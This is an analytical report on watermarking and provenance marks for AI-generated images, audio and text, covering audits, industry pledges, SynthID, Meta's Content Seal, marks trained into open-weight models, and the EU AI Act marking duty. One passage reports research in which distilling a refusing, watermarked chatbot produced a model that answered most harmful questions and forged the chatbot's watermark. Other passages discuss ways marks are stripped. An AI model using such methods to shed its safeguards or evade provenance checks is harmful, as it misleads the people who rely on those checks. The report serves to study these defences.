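*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used systems that make images from text. Ten ranked high in a Google search for "AI image generation" and came from developers that had trained their own models, such as OpenAI and Midjourney. The same search on Google and in Apple's App Store produced another 30 websites and apps. Half disclosed that they used other companies' models, and half offered a generator under their own brand without saying whose model it ran on. The last ten systems ran on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models.

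The researchers made at least two images with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked for an image of a flood in Maastricht instead. They searched the files for metadata, content credentials and watermarks, and read each system's documentation and any public code.

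Nineteen systems (38%) passed the test for machine-readable marking, either because the researchers could detect a mark or because the provider's documentation described one. Only four (8%) passed the test for deepfake labels, which required a system to put a visible label in the saved image automatically. Another five added a visible label that users could switch off or avoid by paying.

| Type of provider | Systems | Machine-readable mark | Mark on only some images | Visible label on every image |
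|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer using its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| App or website using another company's model | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| System hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Own brand, model undisclosed | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers call the marking by these 38% of systems "adequate", which seems generous. The group includes the five systems that marked only some of their images and six that used only plain metadata, which anyone can delete or edit. If the test had required a signed credential or an invisible watermark on every image, only eight systems (16%) would have passed.

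In other ways, the 38% figure may be too low. The researchers had detectors for only two kinds of invisible watermark, Google's and one from an open-source library, so they could have missed others that the providers had not disclosed. The figure also gives every system equal weight, so ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure phone app. The share of AI images with a mark was therefore probably well above 38%.

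Companies that had signed the White House pledge ran five of the 50 systems themselves: ChatGPT, Gemini, Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. All five had a mark, compared with 14 of the other 45. The low overall figure therefore mostly reflects firms that had not signed. It is weak evidence that signatories broke the pledge, but it shows how little of the market the pledge covered.

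It is harder to say whether the pledge caused the signatories to mark their images. Four of the six developers that used their own models but had not signed also marked their images, though three of those four used only plain metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large developers have their own reasons to mark images. Many run a search engine or social network and may want to keep AI images out of it, or out of the data they use to train new models.

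A developer's marks also did not always carry over to other companies' products built on its models. OpenAI added credentials to images in ChatGPT, but companies that paid for access to its models did not automatically get them. The researchers found no machine-readable mark on images from DaVinci, an app that offered OpenAI's DALL-E among its models. Six systems carried an invisible watermark made with the library that Stability AI and the image developer Black Forest Labs use, but their providers had not disclosed it. Many other apps built on those two developers' models had no such watermark.

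### What signatories reported

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators covering all eight commitments. The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The provenance commitment had the highest average of the eight, at 92%, and fourteen companies earned full points.

That 92% is misleading, because half of the signatories did not make audio or visual models and so met the item without doing anything. The other eight companies averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Only Apple and Stability AI, the two of the eight not on C2PA's steering committee, lost points. Apple scored zero, and the averages imply that Stability AI met three of the four indicators.

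The bar for full points is fairly low. The score is yes-or-no, so it doesn't measure how many of a company's products carry the mark or how often the mark survives a screenshot. OpenAI earned full points based on evidence from before the end of 2024, when its images had content credentials but no SynthID watermark.

The evidence on the Munich accord is weaker still. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025) reviews what the 27 signatories reported on three occasions: in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, in an update for the accord's website, and in reply to the center's questions in December 2024. Warner heard from 85% of them, but fewer than half took either of the other opportunities. Across all three, companies addressed an average of two-thirds of their eight commitments.

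The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met based on what companies reported, without checking whether their claims were true. It then used each company's best rating from the three occasions. Amazon told Warner that it put invisible watermarks on images from its Titan generator and was working on C2PA, and the center rated its commitment on provenance technology "partially met". In December, Amazon reported watermarks for both images and video and C2PA-based metadata for a newer generator, Nova Canvas, and the center raised the rating to "met", according to its company-by-company ratings. Amazon may well have improved its marking during those months, but the higher rating shows only that it reported more.

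Outsiders could not verify many of these claims because the accord gave them no right to audit the companies and set no common measures of progress. Some replies also contained little to verify. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation, without describing anything it had done there. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain how they detected AI content.

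Marks on images should be easier to verify than most safety promises, since anyone can generate an image and check the file for metadata. To check for an invisible watermark, an auditor also needs the developer's detector.

### How an image watermark works

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's SynthID watermark for images, which uses two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. After an AI model generates a picture, the encoder makes small changes to its pixels. The decoder receives only a copy of the picture, perhaps cropped or compressed, without the original or the user's prompt. It estimates whether the mark is present and can read a short hidden message, called the *payload*, which can carry more information about the picture's origin.

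Engineers usually train the encoder and decoder together. The encoder marks a picture, software distorts it, and the decoder tries to find the mark. Training then adjusts both networks so that the decoder succeeds more often while the mark stays hard to see.

Developers have to trade off how invisible, durable and informative a watermark is. Larger changes to the pixels survive more editing but are easier to notice, and a longer message leaves less signal for each of its parts. A visible mark could easily be both durable and informative. Google prioritizes picture quality, which it tests mainly by asking people to look for flaws.

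Google's encoder adds the watermark to finished pictures, so it can work with any image model, including those of other companies. Some other schemes add the watermark while the model generates the picture. A few of these provably do not harm quality, but they can make a model's pictures less varied. Google's approach avoids that problem, but its encoder must be fast enough to add only a few percent to the time it takes to generate each picture.

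Image watermarks can be much more reliable than text watermarks, since a picture has far more room for a hidden signal. Rijo reports that in Google's tests, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners detected 99.72% of watermarked images under the worst-case edits tested, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The next-best method detected 83.37%.

These results come from Google and cover only the kinds of edits its researchers chose. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. It also noted that people have published tools they say can remove SynthID. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

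### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has clearly improved how it marks images. It began adding content credentials to DALL-E 3 images in 2024 and later extended them to its newer image generator and to Sora. But for more than two years, anyone could remove the only machine-readable mark on ChatGPT's images by taking a screenshot. In May 2026, OpenAI added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, the interface through which other companies use its models. Including the API should carry the watermark into other companies' apps, where the 2025 audit found that marks were often missing.

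On 31 July 2026, OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio, opened its public checker to audio files, and gave developers API access so they could build checks into their own software. It had previously used a different audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning system.

The checker looks for both SynthID and content credentials. If it finds neither, it makes no definite judgement, which is sensible given how easily credentials are lost. It recognises only OpenAI's content. The EBU found that it did not accept video, so journalists were trying to check screenshots from videos instead. Pictures that OpenAI's tools made before May 2026 have no SynthID watermark, so the checker will miss any that have also lost their credentials.

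Google started with a watermark rather than metadata. It announced SynthID for images in August 2023, and by October 2025 it was marking all of its AI-generated imagery, according to Gowal and colleagues. When Google later added image checks to its Gemini app, it had marked over 20 billion items, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. By May 2026 the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to Rijo. By October it was more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

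The total has grown by an average of more than half a billion items a day since May. Google supplied all of these totals, and the latest includes some content from partners. They show that marking at this scale is feasible, but they don't establish what share of the AI images people see are marked, because nobody knows how many unmarked ones there are.

Google was slower to let other people check for the mark. Kohli's *SynthID Detector* (2025) announced a detector in May 2025, but for over a year only selected journalists, researchers and other testers could use it. Other people could ask the Gemini app, which could detect only Google's own content. The detector that opened to everyone in October 2026 also covers content from OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon, which would be a large change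 for a company that scored zero on provenance in Wang and colleagues' audit.

For images, the detector reports only whether it found a mark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments are marked. This helps when someone has put a few seconds of AI footage into a real recording. Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, objected that companies should make checking as easy as possible, but Google told him there was no other way to log in.

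The portal's terms are a bigger obstacle to research. According to Rijo, they set daily limits and ban bulk checks by software. People can check a single picture, but a researcher could not use the portal to measure how much of a social network's content carries SynthID. OpenAI's API access is more useful for this, though only for OpenAI's content.

### Meta's separate watermark

In early 2024, Meta described a fuller set of marks than either company. Its policy chief, Nick Clegg, said that Meta's AI images had visible markers, invisible watermarks and metadata, IPTC reported. The visible marker appeared only on photorealistic images, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026), an overview of policy and technology.

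When Meta launched a new generator, Muse Image, in July 2026, it kept an invisible watermark, Content Seal, but dropped the visible logo. Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* reports that Content Seal is not compatible with SynthID or C2PA. People therefore need a separate tool to check pictures for Meta's watermark. Meta published one with the new model, but it could not identify pictures from the company's earlier models, and Engadget's reporter reached a daily limit after checking a handful of files.

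Meta claimed that Content Seal survives cropping. Reuters reporters Vyas and Davis (2026) tested this with 40 images from Muse Image in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*. Meta's detector recognised all 40 originals, but often failed when the reporters cropped them to a half or a third of their size. Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026) reports that it recognised only 45% of the cropped images. Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*, gives the figure as 55%, but also reports that the detector missed more than half, which fits Clubic's figure better.

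According to the EBU, Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. That limitation is reasonable for a new product, but Meta also told users that a negative result meant an image was "unlikely" to have come from its AI. This claim is too strong for cropped pictures. Suppose half of the heavily cropped pictures that someone checks come from Muse Image, and the tool detects 45% of those and never flags the others. A negative result would then reduce the chance that a picture came from Muse Image from 50% to only about 35%.

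The public can now check for Meta's watermark, which Rijsbosch and colleagues could not do in 2025 because Meta did not share a detector. But viewers no longer see the logo. Engadget reported that earlier in 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, was also "concerned" that Meta marked the output of its own tools inconsistently.

### Microsoft, Midjourney and xAI

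There is less evidence on the other large image generators, and most of it is older. In 2025 Rijsbosch and colleagues found content credentials on pictures from Microsoft's Bing Image Creator but did not detect a watermark.

Midjourney and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used only plain metadata in the 2025 test. Either may have added more since then. *California AI Transparency Act Operative* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, Midjourney's pictures had no C2PA credentials and no documented invisible watermark. This is consistent with the earlier test, but the article is anonymous and relies on other websites' tracking, so it deserves little weight.

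| Developer | Machine-readable marks | Visible mark on images | Main evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content credentials on images and video; SynthID on images and audio | None in ChatGPT | 2026 |
| Google | SynthID on images, video and audio; content credentials | Optional since August 2026 | 2026 |
| Meta | IPTC metadata tag (March); Content Seal on Muse Image (July) | None on Muse Image | 2026 |
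| Microsoft | Content credentials on Bing images | None | 2025 |
| Midjourney | Plain metadata | None | 2025 |
| xAI | Plain metadata | None | 2025 |

Some smaller or more specialised providers do more than Midjourney and xAI did. In August 2026 Adobe began attaching content credentials automatically to AI content from its marketing software for large companies, and customers cannot turn them off, according to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*. That summer TikTok's owner, ByteDance, previewed a public checker for images and videos from its own apps. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, told Warner that it had released a classifier to recognise its own audio, according to the Brennan Center.

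### Google's optional visible mark

On 14 August 2026, Google began letting users turn off the visible mark on images, videos and music from Gemini and its video tool Flow. The invisible SynthID watermark and the C2PA metadata stay in the file. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* reports that the option is unavailable where the law requires a visible mark, as in China. According to Search Engine Journal, a change to the setting applies to everything the user makes afterwards.

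Josh Woodward, the Google executive in charge of Gemini, said the company was balancing "creative control and safety", and called the change a "papercut fixed". Users had complained about the logo. In *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the Omni video model wrote that the logo made its output useless for anything from an Instagram post to a feature film, but had no objection to the invisible watermark. Another post, *Regression*, reported a fault in Flow, which treated the logo as an object in the scene and animated it when someone turned a marked picture into a video.

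TechRadar warned that removing the logo would make AI content harder to spot. Ordinary viewers cannot see SynthID, so without the logo most of them depend on a platform's label. Platforms labelled only 61% of AI files in September's upload test.

We can roughly estimate how much could be lost by assuming that every picture used to reach viewers with its logo intact, and that platforms label 61% of pictures whether or not they have a logo. If half of users turn the logo off, about 80% of pictures will still have a logo or a label. If everyone does, only 61% will. The loss may be smaller for Google, because platforms labelled all seven Gemini files in that test.

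Visible marks are also easy to remove, so viewers mainly see them on pictures from people who don't bother to hide that they used AI. Such pictures can still mislead, especially after strangers share them without the original caption.

Whether this counts as erosion depends on the starting point. The 2025 audit found no visible mark on Gemini's pictures, and the complaint in *Regression* describes the logo as a recent addition. Google therefore weakened a protection it had added fairly recently, and its images still carry more signals than in 2023. The logo also seems to remain on by default, since researchers in September's upload test still found it on Gemini's files. The White House pledge required provenance or watermarking but not a visible mark, so Google did not breach it.

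Google's decision is still a mild case of dilution, and it looks less isolated when compared with its competitors' decisions. ChatGPT's images have no visible mark, and Meta had dropped its logo a month earlier. Some of the smaller companies in the 2025 audit removed their logos only for paying customers, so unmarked pictures evidently have commercial value. Competition probably contributed to Google's decision, though Woodward did not mention it.

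### What the audits are too old to show

The audits predate most of these changes. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, and the Brennan Center made its last request for information that month. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested models such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.1. None of the three audits covers OpenAI's use of SynthID, Meta's Content Seal or the public checkers. Their figures are useful as a baseline, but the 38% figure does not show what share of image generators mark their output today.

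The upload test of September 2026 is newer but much narrower. Nine of its ten tools produced files with machine-readable signals, compared with eight of the ten developers with their own models in 2025. The samples are too small for this difference to be evidence that more developers have begun marking. The marks themselves have improved more clearly, particularly at OpenAI, whose images no longer depend on metadata alone. The test also took place after the European marking duty had begun, so it can't show what companies would have done voluntarily.

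OpenAI's and Google's commitments to mark images and audio have not eroded. Both companies added machine-readable marks and gave the public ways to check them. OpenAI's image watermark and Google's early use of SynthID came before the European duty applied, but companies may have been preparing for that law, so even the changes of early 2026 are imperfect evidence of what a voluntary promise can achieve.

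In June 2026 *AI Watermarking* still described marking as "limited but growing" and most common for images. Checking for marks is also fragmented, so someone who receives a suspicious video may need to try Google's, Meta's and ByteDance's detectors and then look for content credentials. OpenAI's checker may not accept the file.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns little-known apps. In 2025, 21 of the 30 websites and apps built on other companies' models, or on models they did not name, had no detectable mark on their output. Output from those that use OpenAI's API should now carry the SynthID watermark unless they remove it. For the rest, it is unclear whether anything has changed.

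## What do open-weight models do to marking pledges?

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. When an app uses OpenAI's API, OpenAI marks each picture on its own servers before the app receives it. An app built on an open-weight model runs its own copy, so the model's developer never sees the output. Meta and Stability AI signed the White House pledge and also publish weights, so people can make AI content with their models on machines that neither company controls.

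### Why control ends at download

Software around the model adds most marks, on both text and images. Customers of a hosted service can't change this software, but someone who runs a downloaded model chooses their own software and can leave the watermark out.

An early example is the original release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, which came with a watermark. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Stable Signature* that anyone could disable it with a trivial change to the code. People can also lose a watermark by accident. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that the program that runs a language model may not turn on watermarking by default, or may not support it.

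Content credentials have the same problem. The developer signs them with a private key, and if it shipped that key with the model, anyone could sign anything in the developer's name.

A company that ships an optional watermark has arguably kept the White House and Munich pledges, since neither required a mark that users could not switch off. The developer has to train the watermark into the weights for it to persist after users download the model, so that the model produces marked output when run with ordinary software.

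### Marks in the weights of image models

In many image generators, the main model produces a compressed description of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the latent into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues, at Meta and the French research institute Inria, changed only the decoder.

The method in "The Stable Signature" first trains two networks together, one to hide a 48-bit message in a picture and the other to read it. It then discards the first network and adjusts the image generator's decoder until the second network can read the same fixed message in every picture the decoder produces. The adjustment took one minute on a single graphics processor and used fewer than 500 training images.

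To check a picture, the developer compares the 48 bits read from it with its own message. In an unmarked picture, each bit has about an even chance of matching, so 44 or more would match in fewer than one picture in a billion. At that false-positive rate, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unedited pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their size. Combining cropping, brightening and compression reduced detection to 65%. When they tried to retrain the decoder to remove the mark, the pictures got visibly worse before the mark had faded much.

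In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) compared a watermark in the decoder with one in the main model. For one type of generator, their detector recovered an average of 97% of the message after a range of edits when the watermark was in the decoder, and 95% when it was in the main model. It recovered 98% when the watermark was added to finished pictures, so moving the watermark into the weights reduced recovery only slightly. The loss was larger for a second type of generator, where recovery was about 90% for both versions in the weights and 97% for the watermark added afterward.

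The researchers then fine-tuned the two main models on 50 unmarked pictures of a single subject, as a hobbyist might. After gentle fine-tuning, the detector recovered 82% of the message from one model and 76% from the other. More aggressive fine-tuning reduced these figures to 70% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The message had 64 bits. If the bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses, only one unmarked picture in 4 million would match at least 52 of them (about 82%), and one in 1,300 would match at least 45 (about 70%). A typical picture therefore still carries strong evidence of the mark after gentle fine-tuning. After harsher fine-tuning, a detector that allows only one false flag in a million would probably miss most marked pictures.

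Changes to the main model do not affect a mark in the decoder. However, a decoder mark is of little use if an unmarked version of the same decoder is already public, so in that case Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the main model instead.

### Marks in the weights of language models

For text, Gu and colleagues developed *watermark distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher) that uses a watermark. Both were copies of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. In one version, the student learned to match the teacher's watermarked word probabilities, and in the other, it trained on 640,000 passages generated by the teacher. The student then produced watermarked text without special software.

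This worked less well for more complicated watermarks. When the green list depended on only the previous token, the detector could tell the student model's text from human text almost perfectly. When it depended on the previous two, the detector scored the student's text above human text only 74% to 80% of the time. With Aaronson's scheme, that figure was at least 98% when the pattern depended on the previous two tokens and 58% to 65% when it depended on the previous four, as in OpenAI's prototype. The pattern looks random, so the student presumably has to memorise it, and longer runs of tokens have far more combinations to memorise.

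Distillation can also help people forge watermarks. Gu and colleagues trained a second model on watermarked answers from a chatbot that refused harmful requests. The new model answered 71% of a set of harmful questions, and its answers carried traces of the chatbot's watermark. Detecting a watermark therefore can't prove that a text came from the developer's own service.

Fine-tuning a distilled model on ordinary text removed its watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) studied this problem more systematically in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. They put five kinds of watermark into Llama 2 7B, changed the model in ways users commonly do, and measured how much of its text they could still identify as watermarked at a false-positive rate of 5%.

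| Change to the model | Marked passages detected, lowest to highest of the methods tested |
|---|---|
| None | 81% to 99% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision (4 bits) | 77% to 100% |
| Averaging the weights equally with the unmarked original | 15% to 93% |
| Long fine-tuning on mathematics | 12% to 69% |
| Long fine-tuning on general web text | 10% to 29% |

Storing weights at lower precision is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so it also preserves the watermark, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change that behaviour and can weaken the watermark. This is a serious problem because people often share edited models, and most of them have no interest in the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only 100 passages per condition, so small differences between methods mean little, but the weakening after fine-tuning on web text is far too large to be chance.

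They also found that longer distillation helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. In a test on the much smaller GPT-2, they used about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After long fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found 91% to 96% of passages, compared with 66% for the shorter distillation. The gain was smaller after fine-tuning on web text, and distilling for this long would be expensive for a large model.

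Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) improved on these results in *OpenMarkX*. They let the detector's rule change during training to suit what the model could learn, and trained the model to resist changes that would weaken the mark. Their detector found 92% of marked passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, it found 37% at a looser rate of 5%, while the best earlier method in their comparison found 23%.

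In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) tried to make a model's text easier to detect without making it worse. They built on a method that adds random noise to some of the model's weights and then checks whether a text fits that noise. More noise makes the mark easier to find but the writing worse, so they kept the noise small and trained the model to produce text that fits it, while staying close to good human writing or to a stronger model's output. Detection came close to that of watermarks added by software, with little loss of quality.

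*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces the first watermark designed specifically to survive model averaging, and reports that it persists in cases where watermarks embedded by ordinary distillation do not.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) achieved the best detection results, in *OpenStamp*. They changed only a language model's last layer, which scores each possible next token, so that it favours certain tokens. The favoured tokens depend on the meaning of the preceding text, so they tend to stay the same when that text is paraphrased. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected nearly all unedited 200-token passages, and 91% or 79% of paraphrased ones, depending on the model.

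They then fine-tuned a marked model to follow instructions, which is how developers turn a language model into a chatbot. Their detector still found every news-style passage, but only 70% of the model's answers to instructions. That is much better than the 9% for a distilled green list in the same test, but most people want a chatbot for such answers.

OpenStamp also has limits that greater durability would not fix. The developer has to keep the original weights private, so it can't use the method on a model it has already published. Checking a text requires running both the marked and unmarked versions of the model, which is slow and leaves the public dependent on the developer for checks. Typical scores for unmarked text vary with its source, so Bakshi and colleagues cannot give one false-positive rate that holds for all text, which would be a problem for a teacher deciding whether to accuse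 a student.

Marks embedded in model weights are clearly getting better, but developers cannot yet promise that they will survive ordinary use. Most of these tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest open-weight models.

### What does a missing mark tell a viewer?

Even if every new model marked its output perfectly, images from older models would remain unmarked. How much this matters to viewers depends on what share of AI images comes from developers that mark their output.

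Suppose that half of all images are AI-made, and that detectors find 90% of marks and never flag an unmarked image. All the inputs in this example are assumptions, not estimates. If developers that mark their output make 80% of AI images, then a set of 1,000 images includes 500 made by AI, of which 400 are marked and 360 are detected. The remaining 640 images include 140 made by AI, so an image with no detected mark has a 22% chance of being AI-made. If those developers make only 40% of AI images, the chance is 39%.

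| Share of AI images from developers that mark | AI images with no detected mark, out of 500 | Chance that an image with no detected mark is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 50% |
| 10% | 455 | 48% |
| 40% | 320 | 39% |
| 80% | 140 | 22% |
| 100% | 50 | 9% |

Better detectors would barely help if few AI-generated images are marked. If half of all images are AI-generated and 40% of those are marked, an image with no detected mark would still have a 37.5% chance of being AI-generated even with a detector that found every mark, down from 39%. Persuading more developers to mark their images would reduce that chance far more.

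The overall share of AI images that carry a mark can also mislead viewers about deliberate fakes, which matter most. Someone who wants to deceive people has a reason to choose an unmarked model, so the share is probably lower for those fakes. If only 10% of them were marked, a missing mark would be almost no evidence that an image was real. A detected mark would still be good evidence that an image was AI-generated, however many unmarked models exist.

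### Do open-weight models draw users away?

Even if every large company marked its output, customers who dislike marks could download an unmarked model. Gloaguen and colleagues expect malicious users to do this as open models improve. In February 2025, they thought the best open language models had nearly caught up with closed ones.

Ordinary users are less likely to run an open model themselves. OpenAI's survey asked them about a rival that did not watermark, and switching to another chatbot is much easier than running a model at home. But they may not need to run one, because other people host open models online, and most of the Hugging Face systems in the 2025 audit had no detectable mark.

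The record on images suggests that competition from open-weight models does not stop large developers from marking. People could already run Stable Diffusion without its watermark in early 2023, and Google and OpenAI have strengthened their image marks since then. Open-weight models may have more influence on decisions about text, where a mark can reveal that a student or an employee used AI. But they are a poor general explanation for why companies withdraw or withhold marks.

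Defenders of marking can also reply that most people use hosted services. Running a capable model at home takes a powerful computer and some effort, so someone who wants a quick picture for a group chat will more likely open ChatGPT or Gemini. A company that hosts an open-weight model controls the server, so it can add a watermark just as OpenAI does. This is a good argument for marking as a way to identify casual AI content, but it is much weaker if the aim is to catch organised deception, because a propaganda group can afford the computer.

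### Which open-weight developers mark their output?

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include invisible watermarks with some of their models, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. The open-source library they use lets anyone check an image for a watermark without asking the developer. But the library is separate from the model weights, so an app can leave it out.

Developers who want a more lasting mark can build on published code. Meta's researchers have released code for both of the image methods described above. Bakshi and colleagues have released their code too, along with marked versions of four popular open language models. The unmarked originals are still available, so the marked versions mainly serve as a demonstration for companies about to release new models.

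Black Forest Labs, Mistral and Meta have signed the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that covers marking, according to the European Commission's list of 18 November 2026. The list did not include Stability AI or three Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. A company can mark its output without signing, so these four may still mark theirs.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which makes marking compulsory, applies to AI systems and not to the models inside them. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. If Black Forest Labs publishes weights and a start-up builds a picture app on them for European customers, the start-up has to mark the pictures. Releasing the app under an open-source licence does not exempt the start-up from marking, although the Act exempts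 some open-source systems from other rules. Rijsbosch and colleagues read the Act as placing no obligations on someone who only uses the app.

Putting the duty on whoever runs the software makes technical sense because they, unlike the model's developer, can add a mark. But the law then depends on small apps, which in 2025 were much less likely than large developers to mark their images. A mark in the weights would help, since every app would inherit it. Similarly, the Commission lets model developers sign the Code because they could help the companies that build on their models comply.

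*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that China also requires marks on AI-generated content so that the authorities can trace it. China's labelling rules of September 2025 could matter well beyond its borders, because people around the world run models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. But the labels these companies add in their own apps are not part of the model weights, so someone in Europe who downloads a model gets unmarked output unless the company has trained a mark into the model or the user adds one.

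## What changed when European law required marking in 2026?

When the EU's marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, Google's Gemini already watermarked its text, but ChatGPT and Claude did not. That month Anthropic announced that all new Claude models would mark their text in every country. OpenAI followed in October, but limited the default marking of ChatGPT's text to the EU. Both companies said they were responding to the EU law. The law leaves several choices that matter to readers, such as who can use a detector, to a voluntary code and to the companies.

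### The duty, the deadlines and the fines

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the marking method must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is feasible. The G7 code of 2023 had a similar qualification, but applied it to the request to adopt a mark at all. On a plain reading of the Act, technical limits can excuse a company for using a weak mark, but not for leaving the output unmarked.

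The Act exempts systems that only assist with editing and do not substantially change the user's input, along with systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime. The editing exemption clearly fits a spell-checker but is harder to apply to a chatbot that corrects commas in one conversation and writes a whole speech in the next.

Systems that reached the EU market from 2 August onwards had to mark their output immediately. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave older systems until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Ball estimates that most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer were in the older group. The deadline is less clear when a company puts a new model into an old chatbot. Anthropic counted from each model's launch date, but another company might argue that its chatbot was still the same system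 and could wait until December.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the 3% is higher. The 7% maximum that some reports gave applies to a separate ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, which took effect on 2 December.

A fine of 3% may be too small to change a company's decision by itself. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, two firms each earn 100. One could gain 6 by leaving its text unmarked while its rival marked, or 11 if marking did not increase customers' trust. A single maximum fine would cost it only about 3, so the authorities' other powers probably matter more. 凤凰网 reports that Poland's new AI enforcement office, for example, can inspect companies, set deadlines for fixing a breach and order them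 to stop using a system. Losing access to a national market would cost a large developer far more than the fine.

Enforcement began slowly. According to the same report, the Polish office opened on 28 October and was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. If so, the marking duty had applied to new systems for almost three months before any member state had a fully set up enforcement body.

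Article 50 separately requires organisations that use AI to visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A machine-readable mark does not have to be visible. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a company can comply in full while someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. She is right about the group chat, but the mark is still useful if a platform or a newsroom runs software that reads it.

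### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice describes one way to meet the marking duty. Six independent experts wrote it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (10 June 2026).

Companies can refuse to sign the Code or later drop it, but Article 50 still requires them to mark their output. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, following the Code creates a presumption that a company complies with the Act. Companies that use another method have to show that it achieves the same result. The EU's AI Office has also said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which should mean less paperwork for them. The Code is therefore much less voluntary than the White House pledge, which companies could drop without any rule still requiring them to mark their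 output.

The Code usually requires at least two marking techniques because no single one is reliable enough. Where a file format supports metadata, providers must record in it that AI generated the content, then sign and time-stamp the record. They must also add an invisible watermark. They can optionally log what their systems generate, or store fingerprints of it to compare with suspicious content later.

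For ordinary text, the watermark is the only compulsory layer of these, because text copied from a chat window has no metadata. Watermarks are weaker in text than in any other medium, and there is no backup unless a provider chooses to keep logs or fingerprints.

The Code also exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. This makes technical sense, since even good detectors miss many watermarks in passages that short. But the exemption also covers most product reviews, social media comments and short emails. A company whose chatbot writes 50-word political replies could follow the Code without watermarking any of them, even if a customer posts thousands a day.

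Providers have to offer a way to check content for their marks. The check should generally be free, give results that people can understand, and not retain what they submit. Wilson Sonsini lists end users among those it should serve. But according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, the Code limits access to less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. A company can therefore follow the Code while refusing to let the public check an essay for its marks.

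The final Code is weaker than its drafts in some respects. The second draft required images, audio and video to carry a watermark that anyone could read, but in the final version this is one of several options, according to the law firm Freshfields. The first draft required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", and the final Code makes both optional. Nobody had signed the drafts, so these changes did not weaken an existing commitment. Still, a publicly readable watermark would have made viewers less dependent on each developer's own detector.

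About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, and 266 had signed by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Only 103 of them had signed the section on marking and detection. That group includes Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI content the Code covers.

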